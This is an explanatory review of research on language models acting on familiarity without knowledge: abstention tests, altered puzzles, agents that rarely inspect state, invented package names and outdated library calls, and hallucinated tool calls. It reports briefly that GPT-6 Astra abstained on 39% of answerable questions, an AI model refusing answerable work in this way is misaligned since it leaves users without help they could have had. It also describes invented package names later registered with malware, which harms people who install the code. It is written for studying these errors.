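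Results on the latest models come from tests that use data instead of retrieved passages. *EarthRecord* (2026) had agents answer questions from satellite images, including 12 questions with insufficient evidence. In three attempts at each of these, GPT-6 Astra abstained all 36 times, Claude Opus 5.5 abstained 35 times, and Gemini 3 Flash abstained only 5 times. Astra's perfect score partly reflects general caution, since it also abstained in 39% of attempts at answerable recognition questions, compared with 4% for Opus.

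Opus did less well in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), which tested it on scientific questions after removing the evidence needed to answer them. It could reply that the data were insufficient, and did so 59% of the time. It still received 37% of the credit for the original answers, which suggests it often relied on what such a study would be expected to find.

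## Altered puzzles and plans made before looking

A whole problem can be familiar, just as a name or a topic can. To see how recognising a problem affects a model, researchers change a famous puzzle just enough that its usual solution no longer works, then check whether the model gives that solution anyway. Many of the altered puzzles are trivially easy, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a wrong answer.

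An altered puzzle contains everything the model needs to answer it, so it isn't quite a familiar-unknown case, and the model should usually solve it rather than abstain. It is closer to the question about walking to the car wash, where a strong association can override knowledge the model has. Altered puzzles can show whether recognition triggers a ready-made answer, but not what a model does when it lacks a fact.

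### One puzzle in three versions

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each by hand to make its answer obvious. They call the edited versions unpuzzles. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

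They can't, but proving it takes some thought.

1. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2.
2. The difference between any two counts therefore either stays the same or changes by exactly 3.
3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be 0, so the difference between those two would be 0.
4. A difference that moves in steps of 3 can reach 0 only if it starts as a multiple of 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so none of them can.

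The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, which equals the number of yellow ones. After 15 meetings between a purple and a yellow chameleon, all the chameleons are maroon, so the answer is yes.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 answered yes to the unpuzzle, but its argument came from the original puzzle. It found a quantity that stays the same when chameleons meet, noted that an all-maroon island was consistent with it, and concluded that the chameleons could all become maroon. This doesn't follow, because an unchanging quantity can only rule outcomes out. The model never gave the simple pairing that settles the question.

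For 64 of the unpuzzles, Malek and colleagues also made a third version with the same logic in a new setting. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Whenever fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third team. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on these 64 problems for six of the nine models.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered and reworded |
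|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

The drop from the first column to the second mixes two effects. A model may do well on the original because it has memorized the answer, and badly on the altered version because the memorized answer interferes. Comparing the last two columns isolates the interference. This comparison is close to the test proposed at the start, which varies familiarity while keeping the required knowledge fixed.

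All nine models did better on the reworded version, by 5 to 19 percentage points. For o3, the gain was about three problems, which could easily be chance. The improvement across all nine is stronger evidence, although all were tested on the same 64 problems, so their results are not independent. The models o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the reworded versions, which the researchers checked and sometimes edited. The rewording may have made the problems clearer as well as less familiar.

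Rewording alone can also change scores. Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, found that scores on one simple problem about a family fluctuated strongly between versions with the same structure and difficulty, even in reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. But such fluctuation should lower some models' scores on the reworded problems and raise others'.

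The models' written solutions contain more direct evidence of recall. Malek and colleagues read the solutions to all 97 unpuzzles and found assumptions or steps from the original puzzle in 76 of GPT-4o's solutions, 38 of o1's and 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In 31, 22 and 20 cases respectively, the model gave nearly the whole original solution and a wrong answer.

### Larger drops in other sets

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, found a larger drop with RoR-Bench, a set of 158 pairs of simple text problems in Chinese, mostly taken from puzzle collections. In one problem, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

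Each altered version had to require a completely different method, not just a changed number, while having only one reasonable answer and staying as close as possible to the original wording. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 86% on the originals to 23% on the altered versions, and o1's fell from 86% to 30%. The average drop across the models was 52 points. Yan and colleagues had chosen originals that strong models could already solve, which guarantees high scores on them but can't explain a drop that large.

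Extended reasoning didn't help these models from 2024 and early 2025 much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27% on the altered versions without it and 25% with it. Models did especially badly on altered problems with no solution, of which the text set had 32. DeepSeek-R1 recognised fewer than 10% of such cases.

For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Leading models solved nearly all the originals. On the variants, human markers gave o3 60%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%. The gap between o3 and GPT-4o is only weak evidence that reasoning helps, because the two models also differ in other ways. Yan and colleagues' comparison is better evidence because it stays within one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though that model is older.

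Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also changed the instructions for five small open models, telling them, among other things, not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points, but four of the five still solved fewer than 40% of the variants.

### Riddles for models and people

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave the same 30 pairs of riddles to nine models and 100 people in *The Riddle Riddle*, which includes the newest models in any of these sets. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, simply because that is the next day.

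| | Genuine riddles, % correct | Altered riddles, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1 | 43.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 91.1 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick where there was none. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of all the models on the genuine riddles but worst on the altered ones, where the smaller Haiku 4.5 got twice as many right.

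Fascendini and colleagues measured how well each model remembered each riddle by giving the model the first 40% of the words and asking it to continue the text exactly. When a model's score for reproducing a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. The analysis allowed for some riddles being harder and some models being better overall.

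We would expect this if models reuse a remembered solution instead of solving the new problem. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 could each recite 43% of the riddles nearly word for word, and Gemini still solved nine in ten of the altered versions. Remembering a riddle very well therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a model from solving a changed version.

The researchers left out answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the human scores come mostly from people who had no remembered solution to give. The results therefore don't show that people are better than models at resisting a remembered solution. A fairer comparison would teach people the original riddles first and then test them on the altered versions.

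The models also had almost no chance to work anything out in this test, because the researchers ran all nine without extended reasoning and asked for one definitive answer with a single sentence of explanation. Only this one of the four sets includes models from 2026, so none of them shows how the newest models do when they reason first. The most recent scores with reasoning are those of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, which failed about 40% of the variants that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote.

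### The objection that the questions are ambiguous

Some altered questions have more than one sensible reading, and a model that picks the unintended one may not be reciting anything. The best evidence that this ambiguity can matter comes from a related test in school mathematics. In one experiment in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Apple researchers gave models word problems with an added statement meant to be irrelevant, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. The study took drops like this as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

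*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released the added statements, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. With all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of them to be truly irrelevant. With those 117, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero.

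One rejected statement was that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change his total. One that passed was that a shop gives a discount on orders of 50 or more, but the customer in the problem buys fewer. A model that adjusts its calculation for the first statement but not the second is reading the problem sensibly.

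The rerun also has a weakness, because a model decided which statements were clear and the filter may have kept only those that models find easy to ignore. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the statements, while Claude Opus, which also audited them, kept 36%, and the two agreed poorly on individual cases. The drop disappeared under either audit, which eases the concern somewhat, but human readers would be a better standard.

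The objection applies most strongly to open-ended puzzles. In one variant by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, a man on a hot, rainy day calls his dog from across a river, and it arrives without wet fur and without using the bridge. In the classic version, the river is frozen. On a hot day, the intended answer is presumably that the dog has no fur, but a reader could think of others. The researchers reworded variants that had drawn unintended but valid answers, and rewrote 43 of the more open-ended ones to limit the possible answers. For this puzzle, they asked instead whether it was more likely that the river was frozen or that the dog was bald.

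Some of the altered riddles have a similar problem because they ask "How is this possible?" about events that aren't puzzling. If five people each take one of six eggs, one egg is left, and asking how that is possible suggests a catch. Fascendini and colleagues accepted any logically valid answer, including trick ones, but the models' scores still fell sharply. The wording also misled people much less often than it misled most of the models.

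Ambiguity is a poor explanation for the result with chameleons and football fans. The altered problem and its reworded version have the same logic, so an unclear condition should cause trouble in both. But a model might treat the altered puzzle as a misquotation of the famous one and answer the famous one instead. Better scores on the version about football fans can't rule this out, because that version doesn't look like a misquotation.

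Yan and colleagues tested that explanation by telling models that the questions were correct and to follow their literal wording. Scores on the altered problems rose by only about 5 points on average. The score for o1 rose more, from 30% to 41%, but was still less than half its score on the original problems. The models' attempts to correct supposed mistakes therefore explain some of the errors, but not most.

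### Agents that act without looking

Agents can recognise a type of task, such as delivering packages or assigning patients to hospital beds, and act on how such tasks usually go. They may lack a simple fact about the current situation, such as whether a particular bed is clean. This is the familiar-unknown case again, except that the agent can often find the fact by looking.

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, measured how often agents do look. They wrote 50 tasks in a formal planning language that lists each action's preconditions and effects. The models received only a description in ordinary English, while a program used the hidden formal version to check every action. In one group of tasks, moving a patient leaves a dirty bed behind, and a plan has to allow for that.

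In one setup, each model read the description and wrote a complete plan. In the other, it acted step by step as an agent and could check the current state at any time, but a single action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt. The instructions warned the agent of this and advised it to check the state when unsure.

The researchers defined the

inspection rate = actions preceded by a look at the state since the last action / all actions.

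An agent that looks once, loads a truck, drives it and unloads it has an inspection rate of 1/3. The agents' rate was 7.3%. They averaged 5.8 actions and 0.5 looks per attempt, and they never looked in 58% of the attempts in which they took any action. Unmet preconditions ended about two-thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks and accounted for 84% of the failures.

| Model | Best result with a complete plan | Best result acting step by step |
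|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% |

The researchers tried more ways of planning in advance than of acting step by step, which slightly favors the first column. But the simplest agent also did worse than the simplest planner with all four models.

Agents could have avoided doing worse by reading the full description in four calls, writing a complete plan, carrying it out and submitting the result. If the shortest plan has 10 actions, this takes 15 of the 30 calls allowed. An agent could even have looked at the state before every action and stayed within the limit.

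Looking would have corrected many of the agents' beliefs about the state, but not looking can't be the whole explanation for their failures, because models that planned in advance never looked either and did better. Nothing in these tasks changed unless the agent changed it, so an agent that kept perfect track of its own actions would not have needed to look. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan, relying on beliefs about the state that they rarely checked.

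Adding a second model call to review each proposed action didn't help. With this critic, 66% of attempts ended in an unmet precondition, compared with 67% without it, and many more attempts ran out of calls. The critic received the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state, so it had no new information to help it catch mistakes.

The researchers made the ten impossible tasks by slightly changing solvable ones, much as others had made altered puzzles. In one delivery task, for instance, they removed the only truck in the destination city. Models recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts, although they could say so at any time. They wrongly called a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts. Their failure to recognise impossible tasks resembles that of DeepSeek-R1 and other models on altered puzzles with no solution.

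It is less clear that familiarity is the cause. Three of the five groups of tasks come from the planning literature, and the researchers wrote the other two for this study. The new groups were not systematically harder, and agents did worse than planners in all five. If recognising a standard task made agents careless, the well-known groups should probably have stood out. But the groups differ in other ways, and the study did not vary familiarity separately. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and were not trained for extended reasoning, so current agents may check more often.

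### Guessing the part of the map that is hidden

Looking matters more when the description leaves facts out, because careful bookkeeping cannot replace it in that case. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, tested three newer models, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, on tasks of this kind. In one task, an agent has to fetch a coin in a nine-room building. It knows which room the coin is in but not which rooms connect.

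The researchers instructed the models to follow one of two strategies. A conservative agent relied only on what it had seen and planned as far as the next unexplored room. An aggressive agent guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin, and replanned when a move failed. Some aggressive agents also received accurate statistics about the buildings, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of them.

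When the models wrote their plans directly, they eventually solved nearly every problem with either strategy, but the two strategies used different amounts of resources. The table gives averages per problem over 100 buildings and the three models.

| Strategy | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, without statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |

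Without statistics, guessing saved little and failed often. With them, it saved about 40% of the calls, but the agent still made a wrong move more than once per problem. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a wrong move costs. Let one model call cost 1 and one failed attempt cost f. Guessing with statistics is then cheaper if

2.5 + 1.5f < 4.4 + 0.04f,

which means that f must be below about 1.3. Without statistics, the limit is about 0.2. An agent clicking through a website can usually undo a wrong click, so it may do well to guess. Huang and colleagues advise against guessing where errors are costly or irreversible, as in automating a laboratory procedure.

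A household version is closer to a familiar type of task. The agent had to move an object from one room to another without knowing where things were, but could use common sense about where people keep things. Two of the models needed fewer calls on average when they guessed the whole plan, as they had with the statistics. Gemini-3-Flash, tested on only 10 of these problems, needed about 5 calls either way, but averaged 4.0 failed attempts when it guessed and 1.5 when it relied on observation.

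Huang and colleagues also conclude that models treat statistics almost as facts. They base this on tests in which the model wrote a formal description of the building and a conventional planning program found the route. Models given the statistics often wrote likely connections into the description before seeing them. But the format was partly responsible, because a connection could only be included or left out, not entered as 86% likely. The models were also told to guess, so choosing the most likely connection was sensible.

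Gemini-3-Flash made a less excusable mistake, sometimes writing in a likely connection even after seeing that it wasn't there. Its expectations about such buildings overrode what it had found. When it was given the statistics, its failures from contradicting known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem.

These experiments show that models can hold back when told to. Conservative agents used almost no connections they hadn't seen, whereas more than half of the aggressive agents' plans relied on at least one. Because the models were following instructions, the experiments can't show how often agents guess when left to choose. The older agents in the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues were only advised to check when unsure, and they seldom did. A firm rule to act only on observed facts may work better than such advice, because it doesn't depend on the agent noticing that it is unsure.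 The same rule would apply to a coding agent about to use a file path it has never seen.

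## Package names and library functions in generated code

Models also guess at facts about software that anyone can look up, such as the name of a public package or the functions inside it. Several studies have miscounted these errors, marking correct code as wrong or missing real mistakes, even though public lists show which packages exist and a program usually stops when it calls a function that doesn't exist. Each figure therefore depends heavily on how the researchers measured it.

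### Install names and import names

A package, often called a library, is a bundle of ready-made code. Programmers download packages by name from public sites called registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Using a Python package takes two commands. For example, `pip install opencv-python` downloads a package for working with images, and `import cv2` loads it into a program. `cv2` is the name of a module, a unit of code inside the package.

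Many Python packages have the same name on PyPI as in an import statement, but they don't have to, and unrelated packages can contain modules with the same name. So a researcher who finds `import cv2` in generated code can't check it by searching PyPI for a package called cv2. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such mismatches left 4.6% of the libraries in generated code without an identifiable package.

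### How often models invent packages

The standard baseline comes from *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), which appeared at USENIX Security in 2025. They gave 16 models questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and tasks that another model had written from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code.

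The team relied mostly on the models to name packages, because import lines don't identify them. They collected any install commands in the code, asked each model which packages its code needed, and separately asked which packages would help with the original task. A name counted as invented if it was missing from the registry's list in January 2024. On average, the commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open models invented 21.7%.

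The method may have inflated these rates. The instructions required each list to begin with a package name and allowed a model to reply "None" only if it had received no code. But one task was to build a simple web server with `http.server`, which comes with Python and needs no package.

A model might also list one of Python's own modules, which a comparison with the registry can wrongly flag as invented. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined the effect of this error in eight other models. Excluding built-in modules lowered the measured rate of invented Python packages from 32.3% to 24.7%.

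Spracklen and colleagues also took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Many of these errors are therefore stable, so comparing repeated answers would miss them.

In the other experiment, four models judged whether particular names, some real and some invented, were valid Python packages. Three of the four were right more than 75% of the time about names they had generated themselves. These models often had some information that a name was wrong but didn't use it while writing code, much like GPT-OSS-20B in PhantomBench.

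### Checking names against live registries

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 responses for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. He took package names from install commands and import lines, without asking the models for a list. In November 2026 he published a revised analysis that replaces his earlier figures. In it, he checks each name as follows.

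1. Remove stray text, built-in modules and names that the registry would not accept.
2. If a Python name appears only in import lines, look it up in a table of common import names. If the table links it to a real package, the code is correct.
3. Look for the remaining names in the live registry by two independent methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Count a name as absent only if both methods fail to find it in both rounds.
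4. If the package exists, compare its creation date with the date of the response. A package that someone created afterwards still counts as invented, because it did not exist when the model named it.

The second step made the largest difference for every model. An earlier version of the analysis omitted it, and 26 of the Python names counted as invented by all five models were correct imports. For example, `import yaml` is correct even though the package is called PyYAML.

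The table shows the corrected rates, as percentages.

| Model | Python packages invented | JavaScript packages invented | Both languages | Responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

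The first three columns of figures are shares of all package mentions, and the last is a share of all responses. GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst by share of mentions but best by share of responses, partly because 32% of its responses had no usable code and so couldn't contain an invented package.

Churilov concludes that these models are about as accurate as the best commercial models of 2024. That comparison is unreliable because the earlier team asked models to list packages, while he took the names from code the models wrote. Comparing the five models with each other is safer, since he measured them all the same way. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was no worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4-mini.

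All five models invented the same 104 package names. Churilov found that 54 of these were one character away from the name of a registered package, and 81 were within two characters. With about 857,000 packages on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm, many strings are close to a real name by chance, so these matches are only weak evidence that the models misremembered real names.

He suggests that some shared names come from tutorials that call a package by its module name or an informal name. Others could come from naming conventions. For example, the web framework Ember has a module called `@ember/service`, which looks like an npm package but comes only as part of Ember's main package. These explanations are plausible, but he did not test them. Some measurement errors probably also remain, because the table of import names covers only about 1,157 common ones.

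This problem is more serious in research on the programming language Rust. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, report that 45% of the packages their models invented were actually modules in Rust's standard library. They take this to mean that the models know the modules but not where they belong. However, their method treats the first word of an expression such as `thread::spawn` as a package name, even though that expression is correct if an earlier line has imported the standard `thread` module.

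Other names the study frequently counted as invented include `trefcell` and `thashset`, which look like the standard types RefCell and HashSet with a stray letter in front. Errors in extracting the names could easily have produced these. The study's overall rate of invented packages is therefore unreliable, as is its finding that most invented names closely resemble real ones.

### Packages that exist but are the wrong ones

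A model can also name a real package that isn't the one its code needs. Python programmers use tabula-py to extract tables from PDF files, but a different package is registered as tabula. The command `pip install tabula` runs without an error, and the program fails later or behaves unexpectedly.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tried to detect such cases in code from two Llama models that can run on a personal computer. Their system first checked whether each name existed on PyPI. If it did, a classifier judged whether the package looked genuine, based mainly on how many maintainers it listed and whether it linked to a code repository. The system flagged 179 of 823 names, and about half of the flagged names existed on PyPI.

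Raj and Sahu conclude that checking only whether a package exists would miss half of the errors. Their figure is probably too high, because their system also took names from import lines. For instance, the scikit-image package has a module called skimage, so `import skimage` is correct. But a separate package called skimage also exists on PyPI, and the classifier flagged it. PIL, the correct import name for the Pillow package, accounts for 36 of the flags. They acknowledge that they did not check every flagged package by hand.

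Existence on PyPI doesn't settle whether a line of code is right.

| Line of code | Correct? | Package of that name on PyPI? |
|---|---|---|
| `import cv2` | Yes, after installing opencv-python | No |
| `import skimage` | Yes, after installing scikit-image | Yes |
| `pip install skimage` | No, it should be scikit-image | Yes |
| `pip install tabula` | No, it should be tabula-py | Yes |

A better check would confirm that the package being installed provides the module and functions the code uses. Churilov's method can't do this, so it counts a wrong but existing package as correct. This may make his rates too low, although unrecognised import names push them up.

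An invented package can also become real, because anyone can register its name and put harmful code under it. Someone who trusts the model's suggestion might then install that code. Churilov found that others had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of those packages contained malware.

He had accidentally left the list of 104 shared names public during that time, so he could test whether publication attracted registrations. Others registered 1 of the 104 public names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. The comparison could reliably detect only a rise to about 10% or more, and it is unclear how many people saw the list.

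### Functions from an older version

A model can choose the right package and still call a function that has moved, changed or disappeared. In one example from Majdoub and colleagues, GPT-5.2 wrote a program with LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models. It chose suitable components, but three of its import lines used locations where those components are no longer found in the current version.

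Researchers examined 100 programs that models including Mistral and DeepSeek had written using LangChain and similar libraries that change quickly. They found at least one error in 84 of the programs, though this includes forgotten imports and harmless unused ones. The most common error, accounting for 93 of 228 cases, was importing from the wrong place inside a real library. Only 28 cases involved a library or component that did not exist.

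They then built a system that looks up a library's documentation, has the model write code from it, and checks and revises the result. The table gives the number of errors in 300 programs with and without this system.

| Type of error | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with the system | Llama 3 alone | Llama 3 with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated library use | 49 | 31 | 91 | 48 |
| Import from the wrong place | 35 | 31 | 103 | 47 |
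| Invented library or component | 28 | 11 | 48 | 21 |
| Missing import | 29 | 22 | 53 | 37 |
| Unused import | 27 | 9 | 44 | 23 |

Documentation seems to account for much of the improvement. DeepSeek-V3 made 196 errors on its own, 114 with the full system, and 177 with the full system minus the documentation. Missing knowledge therefore explains part of the problem. But GPT-5 still imported from the wrong place almost as often as before, so having the right information did not always lead it to write the correct import.

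An outdated function differs from an invented one because it was once correct. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that training text contains code for many versions of a library. Old code remains after a function changes, so a model may have seen the old form far more often than the new one. A signal that tells familiar functions from unfamiliar ones would not catch the outdated function, because it is familiar.

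Models also write outdated code for some of the best-known libraries. For *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries such as NumPy, pandas and SciPy, all from versions released after December 2023. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o mini, a description of each change and asked for code that used the new version. The models adopted the change at least partly in 75% of cases, and 43% of the resulting programs ran. When the models were also given the full documentation, 66% ran.

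This shows that a model can fail to use a popular library correctly even after being told what changed. When models did not adopt a change, they had used the old function in only 16% of cases and had more often left out the required function altogether, so old habits were not the main reason for the failures. The models are now old, and the experiment did not include little-known libraries for comparison.

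Searching for the answer doesn't always help either. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), which tests whether models can write code for a specified version of a library, describes a coding assistant that could search the internet but still failed to solve a problem about a mathematical function. An agent that runs its code can at least detect a failed import and try something else.

### Little-used libraries

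Models invent functions much more often for libraries they have rarely seen. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) directly compared how models handle common and rare functions for controlling cloud services. All of the models, including GPT-4o, did well on the common functions and had high error rates on the rare ones. Those models are now more than two years old.

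A small study at the technology company Huawei found an even larger contrast. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) compared 100 calls to functions in outside libraries with 100 calls to functions from one of the company's internal projects. Four small models invented the function in 12.75% of the outside calls and 85.25% of the internal ones. The internal functions were not part of any public library, so the models could hardly have learned them.

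*WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that module names appearing in hundreds of generated programs were never invented, and that most of the names newer models invented appeared only once. These findings are weaker evidence because they are based on how often models wrote a name, not how often it appeared in their training text.

Half of the prompts that Churilov reused concern questions asked in 2023 or packages that became popular that year, and the other half concern older ones, so the results can be roughly compared by age. All five models invented more packages for the newer topics. Across all models, invented packages made up 2.3% of package mentions for the older Stack Overflow questions and 3.1% for the newer ones. For the tasks based on package descriptions, the rate was 4.8% for older packages and 5.4% for newer ones.

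Spracklen and colleagues had found a similar difference and attributed it partly to models being trained before the newer topics appeared. That can't explain the later result, because all five models came out well after 2023. There may be less text about the newer topics, although they could also be harder in other ways.

Errors involving invented names and functions vary with how common a library is, but the pattern for outdated functions is less clear. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites research in which accuracy fell for recent versions that training text barely covered. Training text contains more examples of a popular library's current version, but usually more examples of its old versions too.

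Figures on library functions have some of the same measurement problems as those on package names. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8–40% of responses from six mostly older models used library features that don't exist. The count includes every error in which code used the wrong type of data. Some of these may be ordinary bugs, such as adding a number to a piece of text, rather than mistakes about a library.

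### What frequency can show about familiarity

The fact that models make fewer errors with common libraries might seem to count against familiarity as a cause. If recognising a library made models careless, one might expect more errors with well-known ones. But exposure increases knowledge as well as familiarity. Let k be the chance that a model knows the function it needs, and g the chance that it goes ahead when it doesn't. Then

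error rate = (1 − k) × g.

Suppose a model knows 20% of the functions in a rare library and, when it doesn't know one, writes a call anyway 60% of the time. Its error rate is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. In a common library it knows 95% of the functions, but because the library is familiar, it writes a call anyway 90% of the time when it doesn't know one. Its error rate there is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, about a tenth of the rate for the rare library, because it knows far more of the functions.

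Frequency data give only the product, so they can't show whether g rises with familiarity. To measure g, researchers would have to identify the functions a model doesn't know and record how often it looks them up, asks or declines. In most of these studies, models had no way to look anything up and were supposed to reply with code, which probably keeps g high for every library.

A model can invent parts of a library without recognising the library. The models in the Huawei study made up most of the functions they needed for an internal project they had almost certainly never seen. They may still have recognised the kind of task, or the way programmers usually name such functions. In that case, they would have been familiar with the pattern of the code, much as models can name a constellation for an invented star without recognising the star.

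A small test by Raj and Sahu suggests that unfamiliar names can make a model more careful. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ten requests, each naming a package they had made up. The model used the requested name only once. It switched to real packages in six cases and used a variant of the requested name in the other three. It may have detected that it had no knowledge of these packages, but ten prompts are very few, and there was no comparison with familiar packages whose functions the model hadn't learned.

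## Tool calls in the records of agents at work

When an agent runs a command that relies on an invented package or file path, it usually gets an error. The agent's record then contains the false assumption, the error message and whatever the agent did next. Such records show how often agents act on false assumptions, what problems this causes, and whether the agents notice.

### Calls with false preconditions

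Every tool call has preconditions, such as that a file exists or that a tool accepts a certain argument. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, describe a call as hallucinated if any of its preconditions is false in the actual environment. Let a be the call, s the state of the environment just before it, and φ(a) the set of the call's preconditions. A check ψ(p, s) determines whether precondition p is true in that state. The set of false preconditions is

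H(a, s) = {p in φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false},

and the call is hallucinated if this set isn't empty.

Running `python reproduce.py` in a folder called `/repo` requires the folder to exist and to contain that file. If the file is missing, one precondition is false and the call is hallucinated. Shan and colleagues also give two examples with imports. In one, the agent imports `env` from a module that offers only `Env`. In the other, it imports `textual.src` from a project whose folders are arranged as `src/textual`. Both times the agent was close to the right name and could have found it by checking the files.

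Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) use the word more broadly in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, to include misunderstood goals and badly ordered plans. The narrower definition is easier to apply, because anyone with a copy of the environment can check whether a call meets it. But it doesn't depend on why the agent made the call, so it covers confident guesses, typos and deliberate attempts to find out whether a package is installed.

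### What 4,398 runs contain

Shan and colleagues started from a public collection of 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model work on bugs in real Python projects. They kept at most one failed and one successful run per bug, which left 3,560 failed and 838 successful runs. They searched these for error messages to find possible hallucinated calls. Two researchers examined each one, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed that 9,595 of 120,801 calls (7.9%) were hallucinated.

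At least one such call appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. This doesn't show that the calls made runs fail, because the failed runs were nearly twice as long (about 30 calls against 16) and so had more chances to contain a mistake. The rates per call were closer, at 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones.

| What the agent wrongly assumed | Share of hallucinated calls |
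|---|---|
| A path it gave to its file editor was valid | 36.2% |
| It could import a module or package | 24.5% |
| A function or other name existed in the code | 17.5% |
| A tool accepted the arguments it gave | 12.7% |
| A path it used in a command was valid | 7.2% |
| The editor had a file open, or the file had a certain line | 2.0% |

In one mistake with arguments, an agent wrote `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200, but the tool takes a file name where the agent put 100. All 1,220 calls of this type came from 101 runs, an average of about 12 per run, so some agents evidently kept making such mistakes after seeing the error messages.

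To measure how much work recovery takes, the researchers traced 1,606 episodes that began with a failed command. In 1,120 of them, the agent eventually ran the intended command correctly, after a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 486 (30.3%), it never retried the command, carried on for a median of 18 more steps and failed the task. The figures leave out editor errors, the most common type, because agents rarely repeat the same editor command. Nobody knows how much work it takes to recover from those errors.

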